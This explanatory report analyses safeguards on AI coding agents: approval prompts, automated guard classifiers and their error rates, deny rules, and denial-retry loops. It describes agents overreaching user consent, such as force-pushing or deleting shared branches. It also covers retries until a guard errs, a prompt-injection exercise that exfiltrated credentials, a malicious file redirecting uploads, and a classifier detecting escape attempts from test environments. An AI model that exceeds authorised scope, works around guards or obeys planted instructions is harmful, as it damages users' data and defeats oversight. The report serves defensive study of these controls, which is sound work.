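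*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a more direct example of a ready-made substitute. The alert recommended a drug for patients with kidney disease and high blood pressure, and the order for it was already ticked. Doctors overrode more than half of the alerts. When they placed an order from the ticked default, they signed it only about a third of the time. Many had a sensible reason to wait, such as wanting to recheck the patient's blood pressure.

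The ticked box also seems to have caused some mistakes. A doctor can order a drug by overlooking a ticked box, but typing an order requires at least thinking about the drug. The researchers examined eight orders that doctors had later cancelled as errors and found that patients had pointed out the error in four of them. One patient had noticed that a visit summary listed a drug they had never taken.

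### Why people work around the rules

People may change what they do to avoid a hard stop that gets in their way. Of the ten studies in the Yale review that reported on users' experience, three found that clinicians disliked the stops and devised workarounds. In one hospital, the computer required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy in a template for their notes. Doctors recorded it no more often than before and said they were avoiding the template. In another study, the researchers suspected that staff were entering false values to stay below the threshold for an alert. A third study found that many doctors took the fastest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this left contradictory information in the patient's record.

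These findings differ in strength. The unchanged recording rate was measured, doctors themselves reported avoiding the template, and the false values are only suspected. TechTarget also notes that the studies with better acceptance attributed it to working closely with users and responding quickly to their complaints, or to the stops being rare.

Research on hospital software generally attributes workarounds to the demands of the job. Blijleven, Hoxha and Jaspers (2022), in *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems*, trace them to mismatches between how the software organises work and how staff prefer to do it, and warn that workarounds often endanger patients. The interview study *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* treats workarounds as problem-solving by people whose computers are slow or hard to use. On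 this view, punishing staff would not remove the cause.

Adams and Sasse made a similar case about security in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), which drew on a questionnaire and 30 interviews. People who had to manage and frequently change many passwords said they wrote them down or chose weak ones. Security departments had told them little about the actual threats, so they also made up their own ideas of what mattered. Adams and Sasse concluded that people broke the rules largely because the rules did not fit their work, not because they were careless.

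The later password experiment supports part of this account. Participants whose meter graded passwords more harshly were less likely to rely on memory alone when they returned. The strict rule made passwords harder to remember than the lax rule did, but did not significantly change how many people tried to remember them. Both results depend partly on participants' own reports of how they entered the password.

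Beautement, Sasse and Wonham extended the argument in *The Compliance Budget* (2008). They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. In their account, employees weigh the effort a rule demands against its benefit to themselves and the company. Employees will accept a limited amount of effort for the company's sake, and they start to break rules once security rules have used up that budget.

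Suppose an employee will tolerate ten minutes of security effort a day. Two rules that take four minutes each are within that limit, but a third four-minute rule would exceed it, so the employee would drop one. They may well drop the most tiresome rule rather than the least important. If people do behave this way, an unnecessary warning uses up effort that a useful warning will need later. The same reasoning might help explain why some users of coding agents choose permissive settings.

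The interviews support the first part of the theory, that people weigh effort against benefit, better than the second, that they draw on a shared budget. An employee who breaks a tiresome rule may have exhausted that budget or may have judged that this rule was not worth the trouble, and it is hard to tell which from interviews. Removing a pointless password change should make people more willing to encrypt their files if the budget is shared, but if they judge each rule separately, the company would have to make encryption itself easier. A company could test this by dropping one burdensome rule in some offices and measuring how well staff there follow the others.

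## Asking users to approve an agent's actions

The compliance-budget theory predicts trouble for any safeguard that demands a little effort many times a day, such as approval prompts in coding agents. Before the agent runs a command, the host program asks the user to allow or reject it. The prompt blocks the agent until the user answers, but it only warns the user, who can let the command run with one click. How much harm the prompt prevents therefore depends on how carefully users read it.

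### How approval prompts work

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, an agent in Claude Code's Manual mode can read files in its working folder but needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Manual mode used to be the default, but new sessions now normally start in auto mode, where an automated guard reviews the agent's actions instead.

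OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks less often. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands freely. Only actions outside the sandbox need approval. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 still needed it, and each would have interrupted a user who was approving by hand.

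A browser shows a warning when it has found something wrong with a site, but an approval prompt usually appears because of the type of action, whether or not the particular action looks dangerous. Most approval prompts are therefore in effect false alarms. They also appear far more often than certificate warnings, so users are more likely to become habituated to them, and they interrupt people who are busy with something else. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) quote a developer who felt that prompts defeated the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

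An approval prompt may not give the user enough information to judge the action. Most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) identifies as the least informative format. A short command can also hide many actions, because a user who lets the agent run a script approves everything in it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the company relied on prompts because the average Claude Code user was a developer who could read commands, but it saw signs of approval fatigue within weeks.

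### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced the switch from prompts to the guard. It also reported an experiment on how well people catch dangerous commands. The company had hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

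Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's guard stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Guard stopped the command | Guard allowed the command | Total |
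|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little as a second check, because they rarely noticed dangers that the guard missed. They rejected 15% of the commands that the guard stopped, but only 5% of those it missed (6 of 116). Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

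The earlier calculation assumed 100 unsafe actions and a 10% workaround rate. Under the same assumptions, a guard that stops 89% of unsafe actions leaves about 20 harmful ones, while a person who stops 13.6% leaves about 88.

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the guard's rate stayed flat. Habituation could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Testers who clicked quickly from the start may have been more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt.

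The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they had less reason to read a prompt than a developer whose files could be lost. They may also have reasonably decided that a destructive command in a test environment did not matter. So 13.6% probably understates how often developers stop dangerous commands in real work. But the testers also had reasons to do better than usual, because they knew somebody was evaluating them and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look like ordinary work.

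Anthropic sells the guard and commissioned the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. But the gap is wide enough that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half. The experiment doesn't show how many safe commands the guard would block.

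### People who expected danger

People do much better when looking for threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The players knew some commands were dangerous, and about 34% of all commands were. On average they caught 66.3% of the threats, nearly five times the testers' rate.

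The players and commands differed from Anthropic's, so the gap does not measure the effect of attention alone. But it suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command if they expect one. Their vigilance also led them to block a routine command to clear old build files 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

Players missed dangers that were not in the command itself. The threat they missed most often, in 64.7% of cases, was a command that ran a script with an ordinary name. The log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. People may not read information near a prompt, even when they know there are threats to find.

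Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people without software backgrounds. In one group, 34 participants approved or denied each of a simulated assistant's 18 actions, which the prompts described in plain language. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Participants blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

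The participants had few prompts to answer and nothing else to do, which may explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The actions were also less extreme. For example, most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but a traveller might welcome.

Yan also had 35 participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the assistant's overreach than the group that was asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until a prompt appeared, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. Some participants joined late and went straight into the rules group, so the comparison was not fully randomised.

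### Approved prompts and rejected plans

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, up from the 93% it reported earlier in 2026. The company takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone can't show this, because most of the actions are safe. If 1% of actions were unsafe, a reviewer who made no mistakes would still approve 99%.

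Claude Code users treat plans differently. When the agent outlines what it intends to do and asks for approval, they reject the plan 39% of the time, so they are evidently willing to disagree with the agent. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it usually describes the work in ordinary language, and it arrives while changing course is still easy.

But people can reject a plan because they dislike the design or want a smaller change, so the 39% does not show that they are good at spotting danger. Plans also leave out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a mistake in the arguments of a later tool call. For example, a user might approve a plan to "delete old branches" without realising that the agent meant the ones on the shared server.

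### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

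Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the guard. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode and still had to turn the guard on, so the comparison was not randomised. Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so manual sessions may have involved more systems where a mistake could cause serious harm. That would make manual approval look worse than it is. People may also have given the guarded agent longer and riskier tasks because they did not have to watch it, which would make the guard look worse than it is.

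Counting only flagged sessions is also a problem because the result depends on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flags in each mode. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 24 of which contain serious harm, and the pipeline flags all 24. If it flags 381 manual sessions in total and 1,000 guarded ones, the shares of flagged sessions that contain serious harm are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. These counts are invented, but the percentages alone cannot rule out something similar.

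The comparison does at least come from real projects, where users had something to lose, unlike the testers in the experiment. Both results favour the guard, and because their weaknesses differ, they are more convincing together than either is alone.

### Users who turn the prompts off

People can avoid approval prompts by telling the program to stop asking. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules are harmless, such as one that allows a code-formatting tool. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

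A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, which is where the 25% used for *b* in the earlier calculation comes from. Anthropic's documentation recommends this setting for isolated containers and virtual machines, which limit the damage an agent can do outside them, so not all of these sessions were reckless. In all, 62% of users had turned the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, though one such click can be sensible.

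Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits at OpenAI. Some users switch to a mode called Full Access, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Others write rules that are too broad, and a "sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command that began with "python". One settings file always allowed the agent to start a second copy of itself with the checks off. Users who keep the prompts sometimes approve commands they don't understand. The team blames these habits on frustration with the prompts, much as the hospital studies attributed workarounds to software that interfered with staff doing their work.

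*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt had not told the user enough to make an informed decision. The reports cannot show how much automatic approval raises the risk, since they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

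*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared five commercial agents and found that users must often choose between frequent approval prompts and an automated reviewer over which they have little or no control.

### What developers report

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed coding-agent users in August and September 2026 about their habits over the past month. They received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing incomplete, rushed and suspicious ones. The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or warnings before risky actions. However, 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside tools.

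Developers who carefully checked the code their agent wrote were not much more careful about its actions. Among those who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the code, so reviewing the code afterwards does not make up for approving actions without close review.

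Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not aware of one. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This does not mean that awareness makes people careless, because aware developers may, for example, rely more on watching the agent work or have learned about the risks through their own loose habits.

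Salerno and colleagues asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. If careful reading reliably caught danger, the 47.7% would be hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The two groups were different, but developers may also overestimate how carefully they read.

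Self-reports can also mislead in the other direction. Approving a familiar command at a glance is often reasonable, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it fails when a dangerous action looks routine.

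### When human review is still useful

Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. In March 2026 Anthropic conceded that the guard was "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The August experiment does not contradict that assessment, since so few of its testers caught the dangerous command. Careful review may well work better than the guard, but people rarely stay careful through hundreds of prompts.

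Asking users for approval less often makes careful review more realistic. Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic. Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with an automated reviewer than under manual approval. But *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in a simulation that fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered. The simulation assumed that each prompt a user sees makes the next approval more likely, so it tests the logic of the design and not how people behave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a similar argument from Microsoft, that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people.

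Users are also better able than a guard to say what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the guard had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. In the branch example, asking the user one question would have shown whether they had agreed.

Developers seem to want this kind of question. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask when instructions were ambiguous. They most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason.

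The wording of the prompt probably matters as well. Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review. They may just be more careful people, but a prompt could similarly show which files a command will delete. Wu and colleagues suggest such previews but leave it to future studies to test whether they improve decisions.

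Some users supervise the agent instead of approving each action. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Supervision can work when the agent drifts slowly off course, but it is little help against a single command that destroys a database in a second. It also requires enough technical knowledge to notice the drift. Anthropic did not expect most users of Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, to be able to judge commands, so it relied on a virtual machine that limits which files the agent can reach.

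Even experts may not judge independently of the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. They chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time, even though that option had been picked at random. An approval prompt that includes the agent's recommendation could have the same effect, so it may be better to ask users what they want before showing them the recommendation.

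## Blocking unsafe actions before they run

Anthropic designed auto mode, the guard that has replaced approval prompts in most new Claude Code sessions, mainly to address two problems. The agent may understand the user's goal but go further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find. It may also make an honest mistake, such as deleting a shared file it thought was its own.

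### Fixed rules come first

Fixed rules settle most actions before they reach a second language model. The program first applies any rules written by the user or their employer, which can allow a particular command, deny it or require a prompt. It then allows actions that only read information, and edits to files in the project folder, since version control makes those edits easy to review, except for a few protected files such as the agent's own settings. The remaining actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to this second model, a classifier that decides whether they may run.

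Auto mode suspends users' broadest rules, such as those that allow every Python program, but keeps narrow ones in force. A command that matches a narrow rule can therefore run with a destructive argument without the classifier checking it, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Users can avoid this with a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, though this adds some delay.

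### A fast filter and a slower check

The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word verdict without reasoning, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it finds nothing wrong, the action runs. If it flags the action, it reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the classifier reasons only about the minority it flags.

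The classifier's instructions tell it to judge what an action would do, whatever the command looks like. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script. Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletion or switching off logs, and a short list of exceptions. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not count as permission to delete branches on the team's server.

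Companies can add plain-English descriptions of the servers and services they trust. Until they do, the classifier treats almost everything outside the current project as external and may block routine work, such as saving a file to the company's own cloud storage.

### What the guard does not see

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. The program removes the agent's messages because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved it earlier". It also removes tool output, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

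Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool output made it worse at catching overreach, perhaps because the longer transcript was harder to read and included the agent's own account of events. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest unsafe actions but blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

When tool output is hidden from the classifier, it can lack the facts it needs to judge an action. Suppose the agent looks up a list of running jobs and then cancels number 4172. If the job's owner appeared only in that list, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent picked the right job. According to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, the program itself now gives the classifier some of the missing facts. It tells the classifier whether a folder holds unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and whether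 code is about to go to a public or a private destination.

### Error rates at each stage

In March 2026 Anthropic published the classifier's error rates after the fast filter alone and after both stages:

| Measure | Test set | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions blocked | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unsafe actions missed | 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
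| Unsafe actions missed | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions the filter has flagged, so it can release an action but can't add a block. It therefore lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate. It released about 810 of the 850 flagged calls in the real data, but it also wrongly released about five of the 52 overreaching actions.

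The 17% is a rough estimate, based on nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action or somebody had flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to detect.

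Anthropic's newer figures come from different tests, and neither replaces the 17%. In the August experiment with paid testers, the guard stopped 89% of the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous. After an outside firm probed the guard with synthetic attacks, Anthropic cut its miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%, but it warns against reading the 7% as a rate for real traffic. The classifier now runs on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, so the March rates describe an earlier version of the guard.

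### Mistaking a request for consent

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened because the classifier misread what the user had consented to. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project). The agent then tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared copy's history. The request was related to the action but did not mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of one action as approval of the next similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version that fixed this without causing bigger problems than it solved.

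Independent researchers have tested the same weakness. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous programming and server tasks for auto mode, and the guard approved most of the actions that went beyond the intended scope. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave these tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old test files but does not say that it may delete only the user's own. The researchers recorded what each agent tried to do, then resubmitted those actions to its guard with and without a sentence stating the permitted scope.

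| Guard | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With scope stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | With scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These miss rates are far higher than Anthropic's 17%, but they measure something different, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human reviewer could not have known the rule either, but might have asked. The Claude Code figures also come from only 24 out-of-scope actions, and the guard's verdicts on them varied, with 13, 10 and 16 missed in three rounds.

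The improvement is more informative than the starting point because one sentence about scope reduced both kinds of error, whereas tuning a guard usually reduces one by increasing the other. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence provided at the start, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so every one was complete and correct, while users' own instructions will often be incomplete and incorrect.

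Using a stronger model as the classifier did not reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's guard missed one out-of-scope action instead of ten, but only because Opus refused every second-stage request and the program blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On another set of 224 permitted actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The study also tested the effect of hiding earlier tool output. With a common checking procedure and a stated scope, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they could not read that output and 4% when they could. Yang and colleagues did not plant hostile text in the output, so the test measures the benefit of showing it but not the risk.

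### Why most blocks fall on safe actions

Even a guard with a low false positive rate can be wrong most of the time when it blocks something, because unsafe actions are rare. Suppose that a guard with auto mode's March error rates reviews 10,000 safe calls and 20 unsafe ones (the mix is invented). It blocks 0.4% of the safe calls, which is 40, and 83% of the unsafe ones, which is about 17. The share of blocks that are correct is

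17 / (17 + 40) ≈ 30%

Of the 57 blocks, 40 stop safe calls, and about three unsafe calls get through. Half of the blocks would be correct if agents made about 48 unsafe calls for every 10,000 safe ones.

The same calculation shows why Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce false alarms. The fast filter alone would catch about 19 of the 20 unsafe calls, two more than the full guard, but it would also block 850 safe ones, so only about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

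False blocks also add up over a long session. If mistakes occur independently, an agent that makes 200 safe calls has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. An agent that gave up at its first denial would then abandon more than half of such sessions because of a false block. The agent's response matters just as much when the block is correct, since it may find a workaround. A guard's effect on safety and useful work therefore depends on both its error rates and how the agent responds to a denial.

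A guard's denial rate does not measure how many of its denials were correct. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, sees a denial in about 10% of its sessions, and Anthropic cites this as evidence that the guard is "doing real work". That may be true, but a guard that blocked only safe actions could have the same rate.

### The guards in Codex and Cursor

OpenAI's guard for Codex, called Auto-review, runs only when the agent asks to act outside its sandbox. A separate agent then approves or denies the request based on the user's intent and the likely damage. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of these requests in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic and denied 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions.

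Cursor, another coding tool, also calls its guard Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it uses a small model that can open files, including any script the agent wants to run, before it decides. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption for the user. The developers tuned it on 6,122 labelled actions from their own sessions, plus synthetic dangerous ones. They ran the same cases repeatedly and treated changing verdicts as a sign that the instructions were unclear.

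| Guard | What it reviews | Actions blocked | Unsafe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | Actions that fixed rules do not settle | 0.4% of safe calls | 83% of 52 real cases |
| Codex Auto-review | Requests to act outside the sandbox | 0.9% of requests | 90.3% of synthetic cases |
| Cursor Auto-review | Actions that allowlists and the sandbox do not settle | About 4% of reviewed actions | No figure given |

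These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the three guards. The blocking rates measure different things. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the guard reviewed 720 and denied seven, which is about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of the total. Cursor's 4% includes both correct and mistaken blocks, while Anthropic's 0.4% includes only mistaken ones. OpenAI measured its 99.1% on requests that users had approved, and since users approve nearly everything, some of the remaining 0.9% may be dangers that the users overlooked.

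The tests of unsafe actions differ just as much. Anthropic used a few real cases, and OpenAI used artificial ones, which may be easier or harder to recognise. Yang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having nine models judge the same 227 actions under the same procedure, though that procedure was not any company's full product. With the original, ambiguous requests, the miss rates ranged from 29% to 87% depending on the model.

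The companies also disagree about what a guard should block. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user authorised an action and how much damage it could do. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, and approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effect small or reversible. Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors, but someone who cares mainly about serious damage might accept a few of them.

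### Forbidding a command or an outcome

A rule can forbid a command or the result it would produce. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which sends code to a server, is quick to apply and always gives the same answer. But it matches only that wording, and the agent can write the same push in other ways without meaning to evade the rule. For users who need a firmer check, Anthropic's guide suggests a small program that inspects the whole command.

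Many of the rules that developers care about concern results and don't correspond to any command. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security rules in developers' instructions to Claude Code with the product's built-in controls. An automated count suggested that the controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, and human checks suggested a lower figure. "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what is in a file, which command patterns don't check. Developers can still include such a rule in their written instructions, which both the agent and the classifier read. But according to Anthropic's documentation, written instructions only influence what the agent tries to do and don't change the program's permissions.

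A classifier can judge a command's results only if it has enough information to predict them. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary build files, but in a badly written project the same command could delete the source code. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built a guard called Caper that saves a snapshot of an isolated copy of the project, then runs the command there with the network off. Caper gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

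To test it, they built 102 tasks in which a tool the user had asked for also destroyed a file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command. Auto mode's rules, with an OpenAI model as the classifier, allowed harm in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. When Caper took over the decision inside Claude Code, with the same model as the reviewer, harm fell to 6.9%, and the share of safe twins blocked fell from 3.9% to 2.0%. In the standalone version of Caper, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins without a report of the effects and 1.0% with one. Without the report, it could be stricter only by blocking both safe and dangerous commands.

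The tasks suited Caper because the harm was never visible in the command itself. On a broader set of tasks, switching from auto mode's classifier to Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0%. Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the machine, such as an email or a change to a remote database, so it has to keep the network off during the trial run. It would also miss harm from a program that behaves differently after the trial run.

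Developers can also prevent an outcome by limiting what the agent can reach. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete its records. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Anthropic, recommends such limits because no classifier catches everything. Developers still need to check which outcomes the limits allow. Claude Cowork, for example, could contact only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to a stranger's account on that service, because the rule did not restrict which account received the data. Anthropic has since fixed this.

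### When a block should be absolute

Auto mode has some blocks that the user can lift and others that nobody can lift while it is on. Force-pushing and deploying to production can do lasting damage, but programmers sometimes need them, so the classifier allows them if the user asks for that exact action, such as "force-push this branch". A general request like "clean up the repo" is not enough. The block on sending private code or passwords to an outside destination can't be lifted, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

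An absolute block makes most sense when the damage would be severe and permanent and the action is rarely part of legitimate work. The hospital trial shows why both conditions matter, since the near-hard stop on a dangerous drug combination also delayed treatment that four patients needed. An absolute rule will also block some safe actions, as the base-rate arithmetic above shows, and the user has no quick way to correct those mistakes.

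Absolute blocks may also be justified where the user's consent is poor evidence that an action is safe. Users may not understand a command they approve, and even experts can be deceived. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A guard that checks for the user's consent would have found it, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on which files and network addresses the agent could reach would have stopped the attack.

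An "absolute" block applies only once the guard has recognised the action, and a classifier can fail to recognise it. Restrictions that the user states in conversation are weaker still. The classifier enforces an instruction such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. For actions that must never run, the company recommends a fixed deny rule, which the program applies before the classifier and in every mode. Such a rule doesn't depend on the conversation history or on a judgement about consent, but it covers only the commands and tools that somebody has listed.

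Some absolute blocks also end the agent's work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects models' attempts to break out of a test environment. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In ordinary coding, that response would waste a lot of good work, since most blocked actions are safe. It is easier to justify in a sealed test, where the task gives the model no reason to get out and researchers need to know if it tries.

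## Denials that ask the agent for a safer action

Ending the task after a block makes sense in a sealed test, but most coding tasks have a legitimate goal that the agent can still reach. A guard may stop an agent from deleting branches on a shared server, but the user still wants the old branches gone. Many guards therefore try to redirect the agent by explaining the problem in the denial and requesting a safer action.

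### The loop after a denial

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, set out this process as an algorithm. With small variations, other systems follow the same steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, usually with a short plan.
2. The guard judges the call before it runs.
3. If the guard approves, the call runs and the agent moves on to its next step.
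4. If the guard objects, the call does not run, and the agent receives a denial with a reason.
5. The agent revises the call, gives up or asks the user.
6. The guard checks any revised call in the same way. After a set number of denials, the program stops the loop.

The guard in Sun and colleagues' version returns one of three verdicts. "Proceed" lets the call run. "Update" means the agent should revise its action, because a legitimate task has come to include an unsafe part. "Refuse" means the agent should decline and end the task, because the request itself is harmful. Their agents could not ask the user questions, though other systems allow this.

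The loop allowed up to three rounds of feedback. Of 1,885 update verdicts, 93.4% led to a "proceed" or "refuse" at the next check, and 2.5% reached the limit. The loop therefore usually ended quickly, though sometimes in a refusal. Each extra round takes time because both the agent and the guard have to run again.

Other systems set different limits. The guard in *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows two retries before it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person. Codex stops after three denials in a row within one turn, or ten within its last 50 reviews, according to *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026).

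A limit matters for safety because every retry gives the guard another chance to make a mistake. Suppose that a guard misses 17% of unsafe actions, as Anthropic's did in its March test, and that an agent submits three unsafe versions of the same action. If the guard's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is

1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

The three versions would be similar, so a guard that catches one will probably catch the others, and the real chance of one getting through is likely to be lower. But without a limit on attempts, an agent could keep trying indefinitely.

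### What a denial can tell the agent

A denial can contain more or less information. The table shows three possible messages for the branch deletion, with invented wording.

| Message | Example | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | "The command did not run." | What was wrong, and what to do instead |
| Denial with the broken rule | "The command did not run. Deleting branches on the shared server needs the user's explicit permission." | How to satisfy the rule |
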